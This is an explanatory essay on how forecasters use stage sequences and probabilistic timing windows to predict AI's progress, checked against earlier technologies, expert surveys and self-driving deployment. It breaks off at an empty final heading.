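# AI deployment stages and the use of timing windows in technology forecasts

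## What is a stage sequence, and what is a timing window?

A stage sequence is a claim that a technology passes through named phases in a fixed order. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) take this form: AI gains an ability, companies build products on it, firms and households adopt the products, and eventually the effects reach wages and output. Other forecasts give dates, either as a single year or as a timing window, which is a stated span of years together with the probability that the event falls inside it. For example, "between 2028 and 2041, with 80% probability" is a timing window, but "around 2031" is not because it gives neither a span nor a probability, and "2028 to 2041" is not because it gives no probability.

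Forecasters combine the two ideas when they use stages to estimate dates, reasoning that because AI has reached one stage, the next must be due. The value of this inference depends on what they mean by a sequence.

### Order, gaps and dates

People who talk about stages often treat three claims as one: that the stages come in a fixed order, that the gaps between them are predictable, and that the date of a particular stage is predictable. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false.

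Marriage and widowhood have a fixed order, because nobody is widowed without marrying first. But the gap between them may be a week or seventy years, and for a person who is still single, the wedding date is uncertain too. Gaps can also be predictable when dates are not. For example, a birth follows a conception by about nine months, whenever the conception happens.

Published AI stage sequences vary a lot in how much they specify. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, drew up five levels on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work). Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as chatbots, reasoners with human-level problem-solving, agents that can take actions, innovators that can aid invention, and organizations, meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organization. The list gives an order but no dates.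 Even the order is debatable, because simple programs were taking actions, such as placing trades on stock exchanges, long before any software could solve problems at a human level.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, working with Sayash Kapoor, divides the path into four stages. The slides by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, give each stage an example and a way to measure it:

- methods, such as language models, measured by benchmarks (standard tests of ability);
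- products, such as an AI code editor, measured by studies of how much they help users;
- early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, measured by surveys;
- adaptation, when organizations, laws and habits change around the technology, measured by economic indicators.

Narayanan attaches "speed limits" to every stage and expects the whole process to take decades, which gives a rough idea of the gaps between stages but no dates. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give dated scenarios. They also think some gaps are easier to predict than others, because users change their behavior slowly but predictably, while institutional reform is much less certain. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing are plain.

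Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went much further in June 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* quotes him as writing that 2025 had seen the arrival of agents that do real cognitive work, that 2026 would likely bring systems that can find novel insights, and that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. This forecast gives the order of the stages, the gaps between them (a year each) and the dates. Altman attached no probabilities, so readers can't tell how much "likely" and "may" soften the claim.

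Checking any of these sequences against history requires turning its phases into milestones, which are defined events with identifiable dates, such as AI first doing a given task as well as experts. Phases overlap, and the choice of milestone can decide the order. If "ability" means matching experts and "deployment" means the first paying customer, deployment may well come first, because companies often sell tools that fall short of experts. If "ability" means only being good enough to sell, it comes first more or less by definition, so the order is not very informative.

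Some milestones have no clear boundary. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers on the ground can see it plainly and plan for it, but once they climb into the first haze they can't agree on whether they are inside it. Ord concludes that such terms are useful from a distance and much less so close up. Part of the spread in a set of forecast dates may therefore come from disagreement about what counts as the event, and evidence about the pace of progress won't remove that part.

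### One forecast, several numbers

An honest forecast date is based on an arrival distribution, which is the set of probabilities a forecaster gives to each possible date of a milestone, including never. In an invented example, a forecaster on 1 January 2027 gives a milestone a lognormal waiting time with a median of 4 years and a log standard deviation of 1. "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the wait follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. One standard deviation up or down multiplies or divides the wait by about 2.7, so roughly two thirds of the probability lies between 1.5 and 10.9 years.

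The chance of arrival within *t* years is Φ(ln(*t*/4)), where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the probability of a value at or below it. This formula determines the rest of the forecast.

| Summary of the forecast | Wait | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.1 years | February 2028 | 10% |
| Mode | 1.5 years | June 2028 | 16% |
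| Median | 4.0 years | start of 2031 | 50% |
| Mean | 6.6 years | August 2033 | 69% |
| 90th percentile | 14.4 years | May 2041 | 90% |

A percentile is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches a given percentage. The median is the 50th percentile, so arrival is equally likely before or after it. The 80% interval spans the 10th to the 90th percentile, leaving a 10% chance on each side. Here it runs from 1.1 to 14.4 years. An 80% interval is one kind of timing window, but a window can have any probability. For example, the same forecast gives a 42% chance of arrival in 2028–2030.

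The mode is the peak of the curve, the point where arrival is most likely. The most likely single year is 2028, but with dozens of candidate years, its probability is only 16%. The mode also depends on the length of the periods being compared. *Exploratory Data Analysis*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes the mode as the midpoint of the tallest bar in a chart, so wider bars can move it. If the forecaster counts in two-year blocks here, the most likely block is 2029–2030, by a little over a percentage point.

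The mean is the average of all possible waits, weighted by their probabilities. A few very long waits pull it well beyond the median. The mean, median and mode are equal in a symmetric bell curve, but for lopsided distributions NIST finds no obvious answer to which is the most meaningful typical value.

A chance that the milestone never arrives affects the mean most. The forum post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that any such chance, however small, makes the average wait infinite or undefined. One can still average over only the cases where the milestone does arrive, but that figure is conditional, and whoever quotes it should say so. The lognormal example assumes that the milestone eventually arrives. If the forecaster now adds a 20% chance that it never does and keeps the old curve for the other 80%, the median moves from 4 years to 5.5. There is no longer a 90th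 percentile, because the chance of arrival never gets above 80%. The mode stays the same, so a person who quotes only the most likely year would report no change.

### Why waits lean to the right

The example has a short left side and a long right tail, as do most forecasts of arrival dates. This is partly because a milestone that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before today, but there is no limit on how late it can arrive.

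The rest comes from how errors combine. The time a project takes is the work remaining divided by the pace of work. Suppose the best guess is four years, but the work and the pace could each turn out to be half or double what was expected. The wait is one year if both errors are favorable and sixteen if both are unfavorable. These outcomes are equally far from the guess as ratios, a quarter and four times, but one is three years early and the other is twelve years late. The lognormal has the same symmetry in ratios, so in the invented forecast a wait of under two years and a wait of over eight years each have a probability of about 24%.

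Engineers who study worn-out parts reach the same curve. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* argues that if damage grows in small steps, each proportional to the damage already there, the time until the part fails should be roughly lognormal. This makes the lognormal only a reasonable first choice for a technology forecast. NIST notes that even for machine parts, small samples often can't distinguish the lognormal from the Weibull, another flexible curve. Forecasters of a milestone that happens once have no sample with which to test the choice.

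### The risk in a given year

Reliability engineering also supplies the hazard rate, which for a milestone is the chance that it arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading because it gives the rate at a given moment. In the invented forecast, the milestone has a 9% chance of arriving in 2031, as seen from the start of 2027. If it still hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, the chance for that year rises to 18%, because the forecast put half of its probability on earlier years. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for the other can be wrong by a factor of two.

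A high-risk window is a span of years in which the hazard rate is well above that of the years before and after. It is easy to confuse with a timing window, but the two can cover different years. In the example, the years from 2031 to 2041 together hold 41% of the probability, about two and a half times as much as the modal year, because there are eleven of them. The hazard rate in each of those years is lower than in 2029.

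### Four years from one forecast

Four people who agree completely on the forecast can appear to disagree by as much as thirteen years because each quotes a different summary of it. A journalist who wants the most likely year reports 2028, an analyst who uses the median reports 2031, and an economist who uses the mean reports 2033. A cautious official who wants a year by which the event will almost certainly have happened reports 2041.

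Something like this seems to happen in arguments about AI. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over dates comes from "people describing different parts of the same elephant". One camp stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements can be true under a single probability distribution. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* guesses that most people who name a number mean the median, but one commenter there thinks in terms of the mode, which they say makes timelines look shorter.

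When a forecast names a year, Ord thinks most people take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", though academics may hope the public takes it as a median. Ord expects some of these complaints in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027*, an illustrative scenario of rapid AI progress, as a precise prediction.

### When the wait is a gap between stages

The same curve can describe the time between two stages. Suppose one stage arrives after the four-year wait in the table, and the next arrives after a second, independent wait that follows the same curve. The order of the stages is certain, because no wait can be shorter than zero. The length of the gap is still very uncertain, with an 80% interval from about one year to more than fourteen.

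The date of the later stage is even harder to forecast, and adding the medians of the two waits gives a date that is too early. If each wait has a median of four years, the chance that both stages have arrived within eight years is only about 40%. The median for the pair is close to ten years, because a long delay in either wait adds more time than a quick arrival saves. The error grows with each further stage that has an uncertain gap. If the waits tend to run long or short together, the range of possible totals is wider, so a forecaster would also need some evidence about whether they do.

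So even a perfectly reliable order of stages provides no dates until someone estimates the time between them. Whether anyone can do this has to be judged from evidence on two questions. Have technologies, including AI, gone through their stages in a consistent order and at intervals that someone could have predicted? And when forecasters replace a single turning-point year with a median inside a window of years, do their stated probabilities match what happens?

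## Did earlier technologies pass through fixed stages?

People who expect AI to advance in stages usually have an earlier technology in mind, such as railways, electricity or the internet. Economists, marketers and consultants have turned such cases into general theories, some specific enough to check. These theories are mostly right about the order of the stages, though sometimes only because they allow no other order. They are much less accurate about the time between stages.

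### Perez's surges

The economist Carlota Perez, whom writers on AI investment often cite, counts five technological revolutions since 1771. Perez (2009) describes a "basic stable sequence" in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*. A breakthrough, which she calls the big bang, begins an installation period of two or three decades. Investors pour money into the new technology and overbuild its infrastructure until a bubble collapses. At the turning point that follows, governments rewrite the rules for finance and business. The deployment period then brings steadier growth until the technology offers few further gains. The whole surge takes fifty to sixty years.

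The dates below come from Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*. The last two columns are subtraction.

| Revolution | Big bang | Turning point | Years from big bang to end of turning point | Years to next big bang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and canals | 1771 | 1797–1801 | 30 | 58 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1848–1850 | 21 | 46 |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1890–1895 | 20 | 33 |
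| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929–1933 (Europe), 1929–1943 (US) | 25 or 35 | 63 |
| Computing and telecommunications | 1971 | 2008 to an unknown date | over 50 | not yet known |

The order held in all four completed surges. But Perez chose the dates knowing how each surge turned out, and some of them have changed. In the 2009 paper, the canal bubble collapses in 1793, four years before the turning point in the table. Only one of the four intervals between big bangs falls within fifty to sixty years. Surges can overlap, but even with the overlap of more than a decade that Perez and Murray Leach mark between the third and fourth, the third lasts only forty-odd years.

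Perez's turning point is a span of years, though people often quote it as a single date like 1929. It lasted two years in the 1840s and 14 in the United States after the 1929 crash. *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age?*, a 2017 strategy+business roundtable with Perez, gives the range as two to 17 years.

The fifth surge comes closest to a test on new data. In the first four, deployment began 20 to 35 years after the big bang. A forecaster who applied that range to the 1971 microprocessor would have expected deployment to begin between 1991 and 2006. But Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, still placed the world at "the threshold of a golden age".

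Meanwhile, the date given for the turning point kept changing. According to Stratechery, a technology newsletter, the introduction to Perez's 2002 book put it at the dotcom crash, and Perez later added the Great Recession. The 2009 paper treats the two crashes as one event in two parts. In 2017 Perez told the roundtable that installation was already over, and in 2019 she compared the present to the 1930s. Wladawsky-Berger, a technology writer who has been in touch with Perez since 2005, repeatedly asked her when deployment would start, and she kept saying that the necessary financial corrections hadn't happened yet.

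To explain the delay, Perez suggested at the roundtable that longer lives have made the older generation slower to hand over power. A 2022 blog post, summarized in *Articles and Blogs* on her website, gives six reasons, mainly China and a financial system disconnected from the real economy. These explanations may well be right, but they came after the delay had already happened, so nobody could have used them in 1990 to set a date.

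One user of the theory, the venture capitalist Jerry Neumann, did make predictions, in Reaction Wheel's *The Deployment Age* (October 2015). He accepted from a 2013 paper by Perez that deployment had begun, and worked out what the next ten years should look like. Computing would be everywhere and hardly noticed, which is roughly what happened in shops and taxis. Innovation would become small and plannable, with "no more wild west", and corporate venture capital would go out of fashion. As the ten years ended, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and the chipmaker Nvidia had just committed to investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a deal that *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes in detail. Neumann had written that success over those ten years would go a long way toward proving the theory, but at least its prediction about innovation failed.

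### Is AI a new surge?

Perez doesn't think AI is a technological revolution of its own. AI depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors, so she counts all three as parts of one revolution and says AI may become its "third leap". Her closest parallel is plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production and spread into every industry without starting a new age. Electricity is another parallel, since it needed cheap steel for its equipment and cables. She accepts that AI could prepare the ground for a sixth revolution, perhaps together with biotechnology and new materials.

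In *李迅雷：AI科技革命是一轮长达50年的大周期*, the Chinese economist Li Xunlei (2026) disagrees, calling AI a fifty-year cycle in its own right that is still at an early stage.

The forecast date depends on which surge AI belongs to. If AI began a new surge with ChatGPT in late 2022, the historical gap of 20 to 35 years implies that its deployment will start between 2042 and 2057. If AI belongs to the surge of 1971, deployment is about twenty years overdue. The theory can't settle which surge is the right one, and Perez and Murray Leach hold that nobody can judge such frameworks correct or incorrect, because each divides history to suit a particular question. Their survey includes authors who count anywhere from two to six revolutions. The economist Andrew Tylecote starts the later waves in 1850, 1896 and 1945, almost exactly where Perez puts the middle of hers.

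Even people who accept Perez's scheme disagree about which phase the AI boom is in. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) places AI in a "manic installation phase", eight years after Perez declared installation over. Goswami also sees the pattern of installation, but points out that most of the money comes from large, profitable companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet. In Neumann's account, funding by established companies is a sign of deployment.

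The bubble is the only stage that has been counted across many technologies. Caixin's *一场尚未分配利润的文明跃迁* (2026) claims that general-purpose technologies always go through overbuilding and a crash between invention and wide use. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout, among nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Three in four ended in a bust, with share prices falling a median 58% within three years of their peak. The sample includes technologies such as bicycles, so it doesn't directly test the claim about general-purpose technologies, but 75% is a useful starting probability and is lower than the certainty Caixin claims.

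### S-curves

Adoption curves are a more modest kind of stage theory. They describe how a product spreads: slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new users. The simplest version is the logistic curve,

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where N(t) is the share of people using the product at time t. K is the ceiling, the share that will ever use it. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the midpoint, when use reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest.

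The marketing scholar Frank Bass gave the curve a behavioral story in 1969. In the Bass model,

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t),

where F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted and f(t) is the speed at which that share is rising. The left side is the hazard rate of adoption among people who don't yet have the product. The parameter p is the pull of the product itself, through advertising or curiosity, and q is the extra pull from seeing others use it. A third parameter, m, is the number of eventual adopters, and multiplying F(t) by m turns shares into customers.

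A 1990 review of published estimates found averages of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With those values, adoption peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q), or 6.2 years. If p is 0.01 instead, the peak comes after 9.3 years. A forecaster has to use the first few sales to distinguish these two cases.

The ceiling is harder still. Long before the midpoint, the logistic formula is almost exactly K·e^(r(t − t₀)), which is plain exponential growth. Early data can reveal r, but a high ceiling with a late midpoint gives nearly the same numbers as a low ceiling with an early one. Here are two invented products, both with r = 0.5, so that use grows by about 65% a year at first:

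| Year | Ceiling 20%, midpoint at year 10 | Ceiling 80%, midpoint at year 12.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 8 | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| 15 | 18.5% | 60.2% |

An ordinary survey could not tell the two products apart at year 6, yet one ends up with four times as many users as the other. Real data are also noisy, and fitting the curve adds bias. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed in 1997 that estimates of the ceiling in the Bass model tend to be close to the level adoption has already reached.

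Anything that grows smoothly from nothing to a ceiling must speed up and then slow down, so the stages of an S-curve always come in the same order. Their timing varies, even for a single product. In the 1950s, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn and needed a separate starting date, slope and ceiling for each US state. Forecasters also can't place the midpoint with confidence until growth has visibly slowed. And because such studies mostly cover products that sold, we can learn little from the curves about a product that might fail.

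### The factory and the dynamo

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David sought to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little. He argued that electricity had been just as slow to raise productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share reached half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, some four decades after the first stations opened.

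The delay had a physical cause. A steam-powered factory had one big engine turning long overhead shafts, with belts running down to each machine. At first, owners who bought electric motors just replaced the engine and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but little else. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and put up lighter single-story buildings. These changes required a new factory, so owners with a serviceable old one had good reason to wait.

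The length of the lag depends on the start date chosen. In a 2005 study of general-purpose technologies, the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau began the electric era in 1894, when electricity had a foothold in a typical industry. That start date shortens the lag before the 1920s surge to about thirty years.

The lag for computers also depends on the starting date. Zhao's *从创新到生产力爆发的“时滞”* cites a July 2026 study by Goldman Sachs economists that puts it at about 15 years, from the arrival of the personal computer around 1981 to the productivity acceleration of the later 1990s. The lag is about 25 years if counted from the microprocessor, and more than 40 if counted from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s. Electricity and computing may therefore have had very different lags or almost the same one.

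The Goldman study also compares industries, which partly avoids the difficulty because it measures time from when an industry invests. Extra spending on computing slightly lowered measured productivity growth for the first four years. The benefit became clear around year eight and peaked around year twelve. Like the earlier rebuilding of factories, computing required further investment, with each dollar of hardware needing at least another $1.70 for software, data and reorganization.

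David's essay is probably the best case for arguing from stages, and Narayanan and Kapoor use the same history to predict slow change from AI. David told readers in 1990 that the gains from computers could still be coming, and they appeared within about five years. But the essay gave no date, and a reader who took its forty-year lag literally and counted from 1971 would have expected the gains in 2011, after the productivity boom had ended.

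### Nolan's stages of computing growth

Richard Nolan of Harvard Business School noticed that companies' computing budgets tended to follow an S-curve, and in 1973 he divided the curve into four stages. A company tries out computers (initiation), their use spreads without much control (contagion), managers impose limits (control), and the company connects its systems (integration). Nolan later added two more stages, data administration and maturity. In *Evolution and Organizational Information Systems*, King and Kraemer trace how a tentative hypothesis came to be mistaken for a theory supported by evidence.

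Researchers who tested Nolan's stages found little support for them. Nolan had listed benchmarks for each stage, such as the type of technology in use and how aware users were of it. Drury (1983), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Stages of DP Growth*, could not validate the stages using the full set of benchmarks, although individual benchmarks were associated with particular management issues. One would expect this if companies advanced in some areas and lagged in others, without being in any overall stage. Benbasat and colleagues (1984), in *A critique of the stage hypothesis*, reviewed seven empirical studies and concluded that they cast "considerable doubt" on the theory.

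Some results were more favorable to Nolan. *Effect of Organizational Maturity on End-Users' Satisfaction with Information Systems* (Mahmood and Becker, 1985) found that the maturity benchmarks together were related to user satisfaction, though individual benchmarks predicted it weakly. This makes maturity meaningful to measure, but it doesn't show that companies progress toward it through six stages.

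King and Kraemer's 1983 conference version adds that, because models like Nolan's are so hard to test, the only real check is to wait and see whether their predictions come true. Nolan's had not by 1983. Because the order of the stages was in doubt, there were no established intervals between them to measure. Companies that sell AI "maturity models" today use the same staged format.

### The hype cycle

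The research firm Gartner has published its hype cycle since 1995. On its curve, a new technology sets off excitement, climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recovers along a slope to a plateau of productive use. Each year Gartner places dozens of technologies on the curve and estimates how long each will take to reach the plateau, in ranges such as two to five years.

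In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's hype cycle charts since 2000. Of the more than 200 technologies on them, over fifty appeared in only one year. Only a handful, including cloud computing, followed the curve even roughly as expected. A similar analysis by *The Economist* in 2024 found that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the full sequence. Many spread without a slump, and about six in ten of those that do slump never recover.

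So most technologies don't follow the order, let alone the timing. Gartner does at least assign the stages in advance each year, which is why anyone could check. It is less clear what the height of the curve measures. Goswami notes that Gartner put generative AI in the trough in 2025. That same year, by another research firm's count, world spending on AI infrastructure more than doubled, to $318 billion. Expectations may have fallen among managers whose pilot projects had failed, but evidently not among the people paying for data centers.

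### Stages as descriptions

King and Kraemer thoroughly criticized Nolan's model but still called it an "insightful organizing framework", and that defense works better for Perez's. A stage theory can be right about what leads to what and still be useless for predicting when. Goswami gives the standard example. During the dotcom boom, US telecom companies laid about 80 million miles of fiber-optic cable, and 85 to 95% of it was idle at the peak. Many of those companies went bankrupt, but by 2003 bandwidth was so cheap that new companies could build businesses that used a lot of data. The example follows Perez's sequence and adds a cause, which gives an investor or an official something to look for after a crash, whenever the crash comes.

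Perez never claimed that the sequence is automatic. In her account with Murray Leach, a golden age follows only if political forces can arrange a bargain between business and society. On that reading, the theory is equally consistent with a turning point that lasts two years and one that lasts eighteen. The record of the fifth surge therefore doesn't contradict the theory, but the theory can't be used to predict dates.

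Knowing why stages came in a particular order also helps to show which ones a latecomer can skip. In Europe and North America, telephones went from copper lines to mobile networks over about a century. Most of sub-Saharan Africa never built the copper lines. The region has always had fewer than two fixed lines per hundred people, but by 2020 it had roughly 80 mobile subscriptions per hundred. In Kenya, mobile phones then let people skip another stage. From 2007, the mobile payment service M-Pesa let millions of people store and send money before they had a bank account. Landlines came first in the rich countries because engineers there developed them before cheap mobile radio. Latecomers could skip them because a mobile network doesn't need a wire to every house. It does need electricity at the towers and a link to the rest of the telephone system, and no country has skipped those.

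## Does AI move from ability to deployment to economic effect in a predictable order?

Economists mostly worked out the stages of railways and electricity after they knew how things had turned out. AI allows a fairer test because thousands of researchers recorded beforehand the order in which they expected events to happen. Their forecasts are mainly about abilities, so the path from ability to economic effect has to be judged from data on use and output, much of it from 2025 and 2026.

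### The order researchers expected

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked people who had published at leading AI venues about future milestones, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. Each respondent estimated, for four of 39 tasks, when each would be feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to build a system for it and finish in less than a year.

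*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) fitted a curve to each person's probabilities and averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The table shows two of the easier tasks and four of those six.

| Task | Date with a 50% chance, 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
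|---|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2028 or earlier | AI can do it |
| Download and fine-tune a language model | 2028 or earlier | AI can do it |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Electricians still do it |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 | Depends on who judges "high-quality" |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 | AI can do it |
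| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | AI did it in 2026 |

The survey's example of a famous problem was the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI "seems to have" solved it, but that formal validation could take several years. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach,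 so a strict reader might not credit the result to AI alone, but he says Claude was far ahead near the end.

Researchers didn't expect this even shortly beforehand. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd puts that survey's median date for a famous open problem at about 2054. The respondents expected a wait of roughly thirty years, but it took less than two. Their date was also slightly later than the one from 2023, though the two figures may be different kinds of average. A panel of experts surveyed in 2025 did better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of monthly surveys, records a median 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

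An error of 25 years in one date doesn't necessarily make the order wrong, since all the dates could have shifted together. Some of the predicted order was correct, with routine programming coming before advanced mathematics. Publishable theorems also came no later than famous ones, but this was almost certain because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is itself publishable. The forecast put five years between those two milestones, but the real gap was probably much shorter, although the first publishable theorem is hard to date.

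Researchers expected AI to be able to wire a house ten years before it could produce a famous proof, but the proofs came first. There is a small chance the ranking was still right, because the survey asked when tasks would be "feasible", and a laboratory might be able to build a wiring robot within a year but not have tried. Nobody can observe an ability before someone builds it, so the survey's milestones for tasks like this have no clear date until then.

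Researchers have wrongly predicted which abilities AI would gain first. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median researcher expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee in about six years, and AI to write a good high-school history essay in about ten. Language models were writing such essays by 2023, when laundry robots were still far slower than people.

The 2023 respondents also named occupations they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers. Some respondents may have been thinking of AI research itself, and writing code is only part of a programmer's job. Even so, probably few of them expected programming to be among the first kinds of office work that AI changed.

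### Why mathematics overtook wiring

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. People tend to rank tasks by how hard they are for humans, which can put the tasks in the wrong order for machines. For example, hardly anyone can prove a new theorem and almost anyone can learn to thread a cable through a wall, but threading the cable is harder for a machine.

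Training explains much of the difference. A computer can check a formal proof with very little computation, so a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from reliable feedback. A wiring robot learns from attempts in actual houses or in simulations that match them imperfectly, and each real attempt takes time and materials. This explanation was available before 2023, and most AI researchers know Moravec's remark, but that knowledge evidently didn't enable them to rank these tasks or predict how soon training on such feedback would succeed.

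In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that AI has mostly improved steadily across many office tasks, a pattern they call a "rising tide". They found little sign of "crashing waves", the sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks that a list of task dates suggests. They asked experienced workers to judge AI's attempts at more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalog of occupations, which yielded over 60,000 evaluations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, with success meaning work that is just good enough.

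If AI improves gradually across many tasks, the date it gains an ability depends on the success rate required. A company that accepts a 60% success rate could say that AI became able to do these tasks in 2024, while one that needs 95% may still be waiting in 2030. The required rate can also change which of two tasks AI is able to do first, if AI quickly reaches 80% on one and stalls there but climbs slowly to 99% on the other.

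AI progress in mathematics looks more like a wave. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Part of that impression comes from the scale. Todd argues that on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so progress that goes unnoticed for years at low scores looks sudden at higher ones. But Todd also expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and put the chance of AI solving a famous problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. The two milestones came close together, which nobody could have predicted from the FrontierMath trend.

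### The levels of self-driving

Self-driving cars have the best-known numbered sequence in AI. In 2014 SAE International, an engineering standards body, defined six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a set area or under set conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

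SAE's levels of driving automation did not reach the market in numerical order. SAE had written that the levels imply "no particular order of market introduction", but many carmakers and journalists expected an industry selling Level 2 cars to move on to Level 3 and then to Level 4.

In its first self-driving trials, Google let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on highways if they kept watching the road. Cameras in the cars showed people looking away for long stretches, and one asleep. Google decided that it couldn't rely on people to take over at short notice, so it set out to avoid the middle of the automation scale and build a car that would never need them to.

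Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Five months later, Honda leased about a hundred Level 3 cars in Japan, the first that regulators had approved. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. Level 3 has remained a rare option on expensive cars.

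The levels could come out of order because they are defined by who is responsible for the driving, which is a poor guide to how hard the engineering is. A taxi that needs no driver in one well-mapped suburb may be easier to build than a car that can safely hand back control on any motorway in the country. Level 4 also doesn't need anything that only Level 3 provides, so Waymo's passengers could skip Level 3, just as some telephone users never had a landline.

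The simpler sequence, from ability to use, did hold. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone in a Google car on public roads in Austin, Texas. The public service followed five years later, and it took another six years to reach half a million rides a week.

### Three stages and several speed limits

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted, divides the path from ability to effect into three stages. Capability existence is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. Operational deployment is when widely used products or ways of working include the ability. The onset of societal transformation is when the ability begins to measurably affect productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

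Separating the stages helps resolve disagreements. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, because they are forecasting different stages. The stage also affects when to act. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety measures on capability, since a dangerous ability can matter before many people have it, while labor policy can wait for signs of economic change.

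But one of their examples, the 2023 AI Impacts survey, contains no usable estimate of how long deployment takes. Its median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for "full automation of labor." According to the RAND summary, full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the 69-year difference an estimate of the gap between the two stages. Yet respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, call the difference surprising and suggest that some people may have ignored that instruction or reacted to other differences in wording.

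Narayanan and Kapoor also summarize their sequence from methods to adaptation as invention, innovation and diffusion. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* explains why each part should be slow. Products need feedback from real use before anyone can trust them, and where mistakes can kill people, developers can only expand that use gradually. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in a 2021 evaluation at a Michigan hospital. Diffusion is also slow because people have to learn new habits, managers have to reorganize work, and legislators have to settle questions such as who pays when something goes wrong.

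Waymo has encountered most of these limits, which can reverse a technology's deployment as well as delay it. Fortune reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several drove into a construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, although its cars had been carrying passengers without a driver for six years.

### Can AI speed up its own spread?

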